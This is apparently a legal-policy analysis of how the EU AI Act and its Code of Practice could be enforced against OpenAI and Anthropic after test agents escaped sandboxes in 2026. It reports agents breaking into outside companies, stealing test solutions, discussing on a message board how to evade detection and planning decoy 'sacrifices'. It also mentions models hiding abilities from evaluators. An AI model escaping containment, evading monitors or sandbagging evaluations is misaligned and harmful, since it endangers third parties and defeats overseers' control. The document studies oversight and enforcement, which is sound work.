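Point (b) is the broadest of the duties and extends to the sources of possible systemic risks. Recital 110 lists loss of control, cyber offence and models that copy themselves among the risks, and identifies a model's autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence the risk. A hacking test with lowered safeguards combines several of these factors, since the developer gives an autonomous agent tools to attack computers and removes some of the restraints on using them.

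One break-in at one company is hardly a systemic risk by itself, but the Commission would not have to show that it was, because the duty concerns possible risks and a break-in can be evidence that the provider underestimated a larger one. Effects inside the EU would strengthen the case but would not be essential, because an agent that can get from a test environment to an American server can usually reach a European one too.

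The Code sets out a procedure for complying with point (b). A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and mitigates them. It must always consider four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence. The signatory describes its general method in a safety and security framework, then applies the method to each model in a model report. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It also carries out lighter evaluations between full assessments.

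A provider could follow all these steps and still assess only what customers might do with the finished model. It would then miss the risks of its own tests, although point (b) expressly mentions development. This gap may give the Commission its best argument, because a company that deliberately gives a powerful model hacking tools should consider what happens if the model uses them on the wrong target.

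In July 2025, the Code instructed signatories to consider loss of control. That would make it difficult for OpenAI or Anthropic to argue that, before July 2026, nobody had reason to expect a model to leave a test and attack a real company. The argument would be even harder for OpenAI to make if it already knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring.

### How Virkkunen's topics match the duties

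Mätzler does not say which points of Article 55 the additional August questions concerned, and Virkkunen named topics rather than provisions. The matches in this table are therefore inferences from the wording of the Act and the Code.

| Topic | Most likely duty | Related part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Security: preventing theft of the model | (d) | Commitment 6, on security mitigations |
| Security: test environments that models cannot leave | (b), and (d) if the model could copy itself out | Commitments 5 and 6, on safety and security mitigations |
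| External evaluation | (a), and (b) for how the company acts on advice | Commitment 3, on risk analysis, and the appendix on model evaluations |
| Monitoring of use | (b) | Commitment 3, which includes monitoring after release |

The requests' link to a legal duty is clearest for theft, because both point (d) and Virkkunen's remarks to Euractiv cover cybersecurity and physical infrastructure. The link is weaker for external evaluation, because the detailed requirements for it are in the Code.

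Uuk reports later questions about the companies' "risk assessment, security and safety practices". These come closer to confirming the link with Article 55 because the wording closely matches points (b) and (d), though the Commission's spokesperson apparently cited neither.

"Monitoring" has two meanings in these requests. In August, Virkkunen was referring to monitoring after release, which falls under point (b) because Recital 114 mentions it as an example of continuous risk management. The later question about models becoming harder to monitor seems to be about whether developers can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. The Code treats making that reasoning transparent as one possible safety mitigation, which also falls under point (b).

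Neither meaning quite fits the failure at Anthropic, where nobody noticed the April intrusions until July. Monitoring after release concerns the public's use of a model, and Anthropic might have been able to read its test models' reasoning if someone had looked. The Commission would have to argue that adequately mitigating development risks includes checking the logs of dangerous tests.

### Whether cybersecurity includes containment

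The cybersecurity duty in point (d) most obviously covers a thief who breaks into a developer's servers and copies a model's weights. It is less clear whether it covers a model that gets out of the developer's test environment and breaks into someone else's servers.

The text supports a narrow reading, because point (d) requires protection "for" the model and its physical infrastructure, so these are the things to be protected. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which incorporates the Digital Omnibus, keeps this wording. An agent's attack on Hugging Face puts Hugging Face at risk, but the agent's own model may still be secure.

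The European Commission's *Recital 115* provides some support for a wider reading. It lists what cybersecurity protection should consider:

- accidental leakage of the model;
- unauthorised releases;
- circumvention of safety measures;
- cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

The Commission could argue that an agent has circumvented a safety measure if it gets past the barriers around a test. The recital does not limit circumvention to people. However, the same sentence concerns risks "associated with malicious use or attacks", and most of the list describes ways in which unauthorised people might obtain a model. In that context, circumvention more naturally means an outsider disabling a model's safeguards.

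The Commission could also cite the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The AI Act does not define cybersecurity, but the 2019 law defines it as protecting computer systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyber threats", which would include Hugging Face and its customers. This argument is reasonable, but the general definition cannot easily override the specific wording of point (d), which identifies what the provider must protect.

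The Code also suggests that point (d) is mainly about keeping control of the model. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the purpose of the Code's security measures as preventing unauthorised releases, access or theft. The Code exempts a model from Commitment 6 if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one. Stealing the weaker model would then give a thief little that was new, so the exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous weights from spreading. But an agent running on the weaker model could still attack other companies, so the exemption would undermine a rule meant to prevent such attacks.

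**Models that copy their own weights.** The Code does cover one form of escape through its security measures against insider threats. That term normally refers to employees who abuse their access, but the Code extends it to models that copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its systems. The protective measures include sandboxes. A model that sent its weights to an outside server would therefore raise much the same issue under point (d) as a dishonest engineer who did so. Virkkunen's remark about an AI stealing the model is consistent with this.

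The summer's incidents are known to have involved stolen test solutions and unauthorised access to other companies' systems, but not copied weights. An agent can attack a distant server while the model directing it stays where it is. An escape of this kind therefore falls mainly under point (b), as a failure to mitigate the risks of loss of control and cyber offence.

Point (d) might still apply to part of OpenAI's incident. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, so they got past at least some of the company's own security. If their route also gave them access to systems that stored model weights, the Commission could argue that the weights lacked adequate protection, even though no model took them. The Commission would have less reason to argue this about Anthropic, because the environment that Irregular supplied probably did not hold Claude's weights.

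According to Constantin, Virkkunen listed secure test environments under "security", but the heading used in a speech does not determine which legal duty applies. The Commission may have wanted to group related questions for the companies' security teams. It can also ask about both duties in one request and decide later which one fits the answers.

The choice between points (b) and (d) would matter more if the Commission found a breach. Under point (b), it would have to connect the failure to a systemic risk at Union level. Point (d) doesn't include that phrase, so the Commission may be tempted to present every escape as a cybersecurity failure. A court might reject that argument if the weights were never in danger. It would be safer for the Commission to rely on point (b) for the attack on outsiders and add point (d) only if the evidence showed that the model itself was exposed.

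### The evidence after an escape

Suppose a signatory of the Code runs a hacking test on a model that is already on sale in the EU, so the Act plainly covers it. The company switches off the model's usual refusals and tells an agent to find weaknesses in a set of dummy servers. On Monday, an engineer sees the agent contacting an address outside the test and reports it. The team leader assumes this is a harmless error and lets the test continue. By Thursday, the agent is inside another company's network.

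The escape alone would not prove a breach. Recital 115 sets out what providers should do if a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", so the legislators accepted that a careful provider might still have one. The Commission would need to know what the company had done beforehand and how it reacted.

| Document | Duty | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of a breach |
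|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | (a), (b) | It explains why the company lowered the safeguards and how it will protect outsiders | The company reused a plan written for a weaker model |
| Logs and test results | (a) | The records are complete, and the company discarded any scores the escape had distorted | Logs are missing, or the company relied on the distorted scores |
| Safety and security framework | (b) | It treats testing as a source of risk and states when to stop a test | It considers only customers' use of the model |
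| Model report | (b) | The company reviewed its conclusions after the escape | The report still describes the failed safeguards as effective |
| Internal warnings and the replies | (b) | A person with the authority to stop the test investigated Monday's report | Nobody answered, or the same warning had come up before |
| Network settings and security reviews | (b), (d) | The company checked the isolation before the test and kept the weights on a separate system | A reviewer had found a route to the weights and nobody had closed it |

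The Commission would already have some of these documents. Signatories to the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. Annex XI of the Act also requires every provider of a systemic-risk model, signatory or not, to describe its evaluation methods and results in its technical documentation. The request for information would mainly add the logs, the warnings and the technical details of the test environment.

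Monday's warning is likely to be the most important piece of evidence, because it makes it hard for the company to argue that it had no reason to expect an escape. The company has to explain why the test continued for three more days. Its explanation might be adequate if the address really looked like part of the test, since one reasonable mistake does not prove that its risk management as a whole was poor. A series of similar warnings would be much harder to explain.

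A company with no warnings in its files is not necessarily in a better position, because there may have been no problems before Thursday or nobody may have been monitoring the models. Senator Blumenthal's office says OpenAI's agents discussed how to avoid detection on their own message board, and some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. If the company could have read those messages during the test, the Commission could ask whether anyone did, and how quickly.

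The Commission could also ask who had the power to stop the test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8, explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about that management. The company has to describe this allocation in its framework and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. In the example, the framework should show whether the team leader was allowed to dismiss the warning or should have passed it to someone else. Commitment 8 also requires a healthy risk culture, which a company would struggle to demonstrate if its engineers' reports regularly went unanswered.

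The result could be different if the company had hired specialists to attack the sandbox, fixed everything they found and stopped the test as soon as the engineer raised the alarm. An agent might still have escaped through a weakness nobody knew about. The Commission could ask why there was any physical connection to the outside, but it would struggle to show that the precautions were inadequate.

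For Anthropic, the most useful evidence may be the messages it exchanged with Irregular about internet access. They would show who was responsible for isolating the test environment and whether anyone checked. A provider can hire a contractor to build a test environment, but it remains responsible for its duties under Article 55. Anthropic could answer that it thought Irregular had closed the connection, but that answer would be stronger if Anthropic had asked for and received confirmation than if each company had assumed the other would close it.

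### Signatories and other providers

Article 55(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with all four duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Act does not give the Code the same effect, and there seems to be no harmonised standard for these duties yet.

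Article 55(2), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, ends by requiring a provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company could, for example, use a different method of analysing risk, or rely on stronger isolation instead of constant human monitoring, if it can explain why its approach protects the public just as well.

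After such an escape, the Commission would ask a provider that had signed the Code whether its framework covered tests of this kind and whether its staff had followed the framework. It would ask one that had not signed what precautions it had taken and why it considered them sufficient.

A signatory writes its own framework, decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and sets a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to resist. This gives it a lot of freedom, but it also gives the Commission a precise standard for judging the company's conduct. If the company promised in its framework that staff would stop a test when an agent contacts an outside address, the team leader in the example broke the company's own rule. It would be harder to prove that a company with no written rule had acted inadequately, although the lack of a rule might itself be a failing.

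A signatory that departs from its framework has not necessarily breached the Act, because it might have promised more than Article 55 requires, such as a second external evaluation or a strict security goal. But a company cannot protect itself by writing an undemanding framework and following it, because the Code requires the framework itself to be adequate.

Meta did not sign the Code. If one of its agents escaped in the same way, Meta could not cite the Code as its means of compliance, and the Commission could not hold Meta to the Code's commitments.

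### How much freedom "adequate" gives a company

Point (d) requires "an adequate level" of protection without naming any particular measure. Recital 115 adds that controls should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". A company may therefore choose among reasonable precautions, and the Commission should not find a breach merely because it would have chosen differently.

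The same words set a stricter standard for dangerous models. If the Act covers OpenAI's test, the prototype's abilities and weakened safeguards called for stronger barriers than an ordinary test of a customer-service chatbot would. A provider that advertises a model's hacking skills would struggle to argue that nobody expected the model to get through a weak barrier.

The Code similarly lets a signatory replace a listed security measure that does not suit its systems with another that achieves the same objective. The signatory cannot drop the objective just because meeting it would be expensive or delay a release.

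Point (b) does not contain the word "adequate", but it can't reasonably require a provider to remove every risk, because that would prohibit the models it is meant to regulate. Point (a) ties evaluation to the state of the art, so the Commission can compare a company's methods with those of other developers, which leaves less room for the company's own preferences. A practice can fall short even if all the leading companies follow it. After agents from several developers had reached real systems, none of those developers could safely defend its test environment by saying that its competitors used the same kind.

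It is unclear who would have to prove that a company's precautions were adequate. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court of Justice held that when a victim claims damages, the organisation that held the data must prove its security was appropriate. Under Article 55(2), providers are similarly expected to demonstrate compliance. But the tax case relied on a principle of data protection law that requires organisations to be able to prove they follow the rules. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission would normally have to prove the breach, though this would be much easier if the company produced no evidence of its precautions.

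For now, the Commission depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Future Society and other organisations complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results, among other things. In her July remarks, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, with the aim of having it running by 2027. Until then, officials may find it easier to show that a company ignored a warning or left a connection open than to judge whether a well-documented sandbox was strong enough for the model inside it.

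## What the Commission can do if the answers are unsatisfactory

According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that as of early December 2026 the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's sources expect it to open formal proceedings in December or January. Such proceedings can end in a fine.

The Commission has several other options that it can use before it opens proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* ("the Implementing Regulation") sets the procedural rules for model evaluations and for cases that may lead to a fine. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

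The Act fixes the order in which these powers can be used at only two points. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and the Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation. The Commission could otherwise skip steps, for instance by fining a company without testing its model. The signatories of the open letter that Uuk summarises nevertheless want it to use "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also describes the powers as steps in a sequence.

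### Four kinds of unsatisfactory answer

| The company's answer | What the company did wrong | What the Commission can do next |
|---|---|---|
| None | It ignored the request | Ask again, evaluate the model, or fine the company for not complying |
| Late or incomplete | It missed the deadline or left something out | Ask for the missing parts, evaluate the model, or fine the company |
| False or misleading | It misinformed the Commission | Fine the company for the answer, and check the facts through new requests or an evaluation |
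| Complete and accurate, but it reveals a breach | It breached another duty, such as one in Article 55 | Request measures, accept commitments, or fine the company for the breach |

A company can ask for an extension before the deadline expires. It has to give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

The Implementing Regulation also treats a digital file as not received if it is unusable, has a signature the Commission cannot verify, or contains malware. The wording is general enough to cover answers under Article 91, so a company would have to be careful when sending logs of a hacking test, which might include working attack code. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it.

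Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company for false answers only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. If a company reported three incidents when there had been five, the Commission would ask how carefully the company had searched. It could fine a careless company even if the two missing incidents broke no rule. OpenAI found further affected accounts a week after its first disclosure in July, so a count can change without anyone having lied. A company that discovers an error should correct it quickly.

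The Commission cannot fault a full reply, even if it reveals a breach. A full reply also makes it hard for the AI Office to call the information insufficient, which is one of the two grounds for evaluating the company's model.

### Further questions and the scientific panel

The simplest response to an incomplete answer is another request. Article 91 does not limit the number of requests, and the Commission can use what it learned from the first reply to ask more precise questions. The reply to a second request also shows more clearly whether the company is refusing to answer or misunderstood the question.

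The EU's member states considered letting AI providers ignore an initial "simple request" for information. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft of the Digital Omnibus with this exemption, under which providers could still be fined for distorted data. Article 91 contains no such exemption.

The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by issuing a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Under the panel's rules, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the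 members, or 31 of 60, must approve it.

After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the AI Board. It can also use them without an alert, so an alert is mainly useful as evidence. If 31 independent experts had concluded that a particular model posed a concrete risk, it would be harder for a company to call an evaluation arbitrary or for the Commission to do nothing.

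There is no public sign that the special meeting of 9 October led to an alert. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists the meeting's subjects but doesn't mention an alert. The summary of the Board's 18 November meeting in Uuk's newsletter doesn't mention one either, although the panel's chair and vice-chair took part in that meeting. This is only weak evidence that there was no alert, since alerts go through a secure channel and the Act does not require anyone to publish them. But the subjects of the October meeting were broad, and an alert has to concern a model from an identifiable provider, so a general discussion of whether models are becoming harder to monitor would not qualify.

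### Evaluating a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds:

- to assess the provider's compliance, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a qualified alert.

The first ground may help explain why the Commission sent formal requests to companies that were already cooperating. Euronews reported that the AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient, but those documents were not clearly gathered under Article 91, so the Office could not safely have relied on them to justify an evaluation. If the formal replies are also insufficient, the Office can rely on those.

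The second ground applies whether or not the answers are satisfactory, but only to models with systemic risk, which probably include GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.

In both cases the AI Office must consult the Board first. The Board does not expect to meet again until early March 2027, but Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting.

**Who carries out the evaluation.** The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Staff at METR and Redwood know the Hugging Face attack unusually well from their audit, but OpenAI or the Commission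 might question whether they are independent enough to examine it again.

CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected to the use of panel members in its April comments on the draft regulation. It doubted that they could evaluate a model impartially after the panel had issued an alert about it. The concern is reasonable, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The final regulation does let a provider submit reasoned observations about an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a high standard.

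Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which allow other software to use the model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation is much more specific, but it does not say what each kind of access is for, so the uses in the table are only examples.

| Access | What evaluators could learn about the summer's incidents |
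|---|---|
| API | Whether a model attacks outside systems when they rebuild the test |
| Source code | How the company's software limits what the model can do |
| Model weights | Whether the model has abilities that it does not show in ordinary tests |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which other systems and networks the model can reach |
| The same access as employees | How the model behaves with weaker safeguards, as in OpenAI's test |

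The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Its requests must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede that work.

CCIA Europe called the access in the draft "unlimited" and wanted the Commission to treat anything beyond an API as exceptional. Uuk (2026) argued the opposite in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. He pointed out that when METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods could not reliably detect a model deliberately performing badly. Evaluators who see only a model's outputs may not notice that it is hiding an ability. That is a good reason to want the weights of a model that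 has already misbehaved in a test, but not of every model the AI Office has questions about.

Uuk also recommended that the regulation expressly cover versions of a model without safeguards. The final text does not mention these versions, but they would fall under employee-level access if the company's staff could use them.

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Uuk supported this because a company that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. CCIA Europe objected that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires and suggested a controlled environment instead. That objection became stronger this summer, when Anthropic discovered its own incidents by searching its records. If an agent escaped during an official evaluation with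 the logs off, finding out what it had done would be much harder. The Commission could avoid most of this risk by keeping its own logs.

A more basic limitation of an evaluation is that it examines a model, not the company's past conduct. It could show that Opus 4.7 still carries on after recognising that a target is real, but not whether anyone at Anthropic had asked Irregular about the internet connection. The Commission needs documents to establish that, and the Act's section on general-purpose models gives it no power to search a company's offices for them.

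Article 92(7) partly fills this gap. Before it requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about "the internal testing of the model", its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk. These subjects closely match the summer's incidents. The paragraph suggests that legislators expected the AI Office to be interested in what happens inside a company's laboratories, but it does not extend the Act to models that fall under the research exclusion.

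The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone (cited by Christoph). The office could probably evaluate one or two models with the help of outside experts, but it would struggle to evaluate every model involved in the summer's incidents while continuing its other work.

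### Measures, and the missing reference to Article 55

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigate risks, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
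- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with an information request.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties most relevant to the summer's incidents. The Digital Omnibus left this unchanged.

If a company's reply shows that it failed to report a serious incident, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request the report, because point (a) does not cover the reporting duty in Article 55. Point (b) requires an evaluation, and an overdue report would do little to mitigate a risk anyway. Point (c) does not require an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore take the model off the market even though it could not request the missing report, but it would struggle to justify that step as "appropriate".

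The gap also matters if a reply reveals a weak test environment. The obvious remedy would be to request better isolation or a rule on when to stop a test, but these are mitigation measures, so the AI Office would have to evaluate the model first. If the company had answered fully and frankly, the AI Office might not be able to say that it lacked information. It would then have to justify the evaluation as an investigation of systemic risk, which would be harder than justifying one after a bad answer.

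The legislators may have omitted Article 55 on purpose. Decisions about systemic risk can affect a company's most valuable product, so the legislators may have wanted the Commission to test the model before telling the company how to make it safer. That would explain the condition in point (b), but not why the Commission cannot request an incident report or better protection for a model's weights.

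A drafting oversight seems at least as likely. The recital on enforcement, reproduced by Springlex, states that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests for measures, and it does not separate Article 55 from the other duties. Christoph also writes that the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, without mentioning the omission. No published legal comment appears to address the omission. A court could use the recital to resolve an ambiguity, but the phrase "Articles 53 and 54" is not ambiguous.

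The Commission could work around the problem in two ways. The technical documentation required by Article 53 covers the testing of the most powerful models, so the Commission could use point (a) to request better documentation of hacking tests, though not better tests. It could also fine a company for breaching Article 55 without requesting any measure, because Article 101 allows fines for breaching any of the Act's "relevant provisions". The prospect of a fine might persuade a company to make the changes voluntarily.

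The Commission may have little left to request by the time it finishes an evaluation, because OpenAI has deactivated its prototype and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July. The Commission would have to identify a remaining risk, such as hacking tests that had resumed under the same conditions.

### Commitments that the Commission makes binding

The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate a systemic risk at Union level, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

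The Commission can accept promises from a company without carrying out an evaluation, so this is the easiest way for it to change how the company runs its tests. OpenAI might promise, for example, to have an outside firm check the isolation of each test environment and to stop any test in which an agent contacts an unknown address. Anthropic might promise to search its logs every week. The Commission cannot demand such promises, but it can tell a company what it would do if the company made none.

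Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, in which a company can settle a case through commitments without the Commission finding that it broke the law. A settlement would suit both sides in the dispute about unreleased models. OpenAI could accept rules for its future tests without conceding that the Act covered the prototype, and the Commission would not risk losing the argument in court. However, other developers would still not know whether the Act covers their own tests. Christoph also warns that vague assurances would teach companies that the AI Office prefers to avoid confrontation.

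Competition law expressly allows the Commission to fine a company that breaks binding commitments. Article 101 of the AI Act is less clear, because it refers to failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and a company offers commitments without a formal request. Under Article 6 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a company does not respect its commitments. It could then pursue the original breach but would have to prove that breach. A well-drafted decision would therefore set out the evidence as well as the commitments.

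### Urgent interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation goes further than Article 93. It allows the Commission to order interim measures against a provider before it opens proceedings, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

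It is doubtful whether the Act gives the Commission this power. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add new powers to it. This one cites two provisions of the Act as its basis: Article 92(6), on arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), on arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. Article 5(3) of the regulation also applies only before such proceedings begin, so it is hard to describe as an arrangement for conducting them. The regulation's recitals explain most of its other provisions but do not mention this one.

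CCIA Europe made the main legal objection in April, arguing that the clause exceeded the Act, which provides for such measures only against AI systems. It asked the Commission to delete the clause and warned that blocking a model could disrupt the many products that other companies had built on it. The association represents companies that the clause could affect, but the Act does make the distinction it describes. *The Law of Stop* quotes the Act's rule for AI systems, under which national authorities "shall take all appropriate provisional measures" if an operator does not correct a problem in time. No article on general-purpose models contains similar words.

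The Commission kept the clause in the final regulation, with wording close to that of the draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Not every commentator objected to it. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's note, reports the power without questioning its basis. Uuk welcomed it in his feedback, citing the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. That principle helps decide when the Commission should use a power, but it cannot give the Commission a power that the Act does not grant.

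The Commission has two better arguments. One is that Article 93(1)(c) already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation, so Article 5(3) only describes how it would do this in an emergency. The other comes from competition law. In Camera Care (case 792/79 R, 1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission might otherwise use its power to end infringements too late to be effective.

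Companies could reply that the EU has since written interim measures into its competition regulation and the Digital Services Act, so their omission from the AI Act looks deliberate. They could add that Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would have no clear way to enforce such an order unless it also counts as a measure under Article 93.

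An urgent restriction would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the Commission based it on Article 93(1)(c) and gave the company a chance to respond. CCIA Europe complained that Article 5(3) includes no right to be heard, but the recital on enforcement already refers to procedural rights from the EU's general rules on market surveillance. Those include a right to be heard before a measure is taken, unless the matter is too urgent.

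The Commission could also act against the agent instead of the model. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Office has some of the powers of a market surveillance authority if the same company makes both the AI system and the model it runs on. These powers could help with a dangerous agent that OpenAI or Anthropic sells in the EU, but they would be less useful against agent software that a company uses only in its own tests.

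The summer's incidents are unlikely to test any of this. The Commission would have to show that the risk was still urgent months after the break-ins, even though both companies had stopped the activities that caused them. A new escape by a model on sale in the EU would be a much stronger case. The Commission would also have to act before opening formal proceedings, since Article 5(3) does not apply afterwards. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and unsuccessfully asked the Commission to remove it.

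### Recalling a model that nobody could buy

Restriction, withdrawal and recall are remedies for products. Article 3 defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available, and recall as having it returned, taken out of service or disabled after users have received it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but they can be adapted to models. OpenAI would withdraw a commercial model such as Sol by no longer offering it to new customers in the EU, and recall it by also cutting off existing ones. It could do both from its own servers. A company that had published a model's weights could not get back the copies people had already downloaded.

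OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's internal test model have no customers. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. If the companies never did that, there is nothing to withdraw or recall, and the Commission could at most restrict a future release. A restriction would change nothing for OpenAI's prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release.

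The Commission's argument that a shared pre-training run makes two versions a single model would create a different difficulty. If the prototype and a commercial model were legally the same, a request to withdraw "the model" would also remove the commercial version from the market. To avoid this, the Commission would have to limit its request to the prototype, which would mean treating the two versions as separate models after arguing that they were one.

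If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Commission could use a recall to ask a company to take the model out of service for its own staff. OpenAI has already done this. None of the three remedies clearly requires a company to delete a model's weights, so the company could reactivate the model later. If that worried the Commission, a recall would be less useful than a binding commitment not to run the prototype again, or to run it only in an environment that an outsider had checked.

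## Formal proceedings, fines and the companies' rights

The Commission can fine a company for what it did while its model was running, even if the company has since switched the model off and a recall would have no effect. The process for imposing a fine starts with formal proceedings. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened any against OpenAI or Anthropic.

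### Where the case stood in early December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that its sources expected proceedings to open that month but thought the decision might slip to January. Stanciuc, writing two days later, did not report an opening. In its latest public statement, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The sources may well be right, but the Commission could also send more questions or take no further action.

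The Commission's December statement contradicts some pages published in October that reported formal proceedings. ctsd's *EU ermittelt* (2026), from a German IT firm, states that the Commission was opening formal proceedings against both companies. It also confuses this summer's attack with a 2024 theft of access tokens from Hugging Face. aimo_admin's *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic* (2026), posted on 14 October, links to an article on the German technology site Golem whose web address contains the German words for "EU opens official proceedings".

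The mistake of treating the information requests as formal proceedings probably comes from the word "investigating", which Euronews used in October. The word was accurate in the ordinary sense, since officials were asking questions about possible breaches, but formal proceedings are a separate legal step. dpa-AFX was more precise on 9 October, reporting only that the Commission had demanded information.

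### What changes when proceedings open

Under Article 5(1) of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission may open proceedings "in view of the possible adoption" of a fining decision. The article does not require any particular level of suspicion. Article 5(2) lets the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so opening them gives it no new way to collect evidence.

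The main change is that the Commission can no longer drop the matter without a decision. Article 6 requires it to issue one closing the proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine. If a downstream provider (a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model) started the case with a complaint, the Commission must hear its views before closing. Victims have no such right, and Hugging Face would have it only if it had built a system on the model concerned and complained as a downstream provider. Nothing public suggests that it has.

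The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if it relied on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A company therefore gains little by getting a case closed with a false answer.

Neither Article 101 nor the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings, though it normally does so in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the AI Office to publish its final decisions on AI systems and name the companies, but has no such rule for general-purpose models.

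### Four grounds for a fine

In the text that the European Commission publishes, Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- (a) infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- (b) did not comply with an Article 91 request, or gave the Commission wrong, incomplete or misleading information;
- (c) did not carry out a measure that the Commission had requested under Article 93;
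- (d) did not give the Commission the access it needed to evaluate a model.

Points (c) and (d) do not yet apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Commission has only requested information. A breach of Article 55 would fall under point (a), and an inadequate answer to the requests would fall under point (b).

The Commission can fine a company for a bad answer without proving a breach of Article 55. Suppose Anthropic had taken every reasonable precaution in its tests but told the Commission, without checking, that none of the three organisations was in the EU. If one of them was, the Commission could fine Anthropic for the answer alone.

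Merger control provides a precedent. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying, during the review of its WhatsApp takeover, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Facebook's staff had known that such matching was possible. The Commission left its approval of the takeover in place, so the fine was only for the misleading information.

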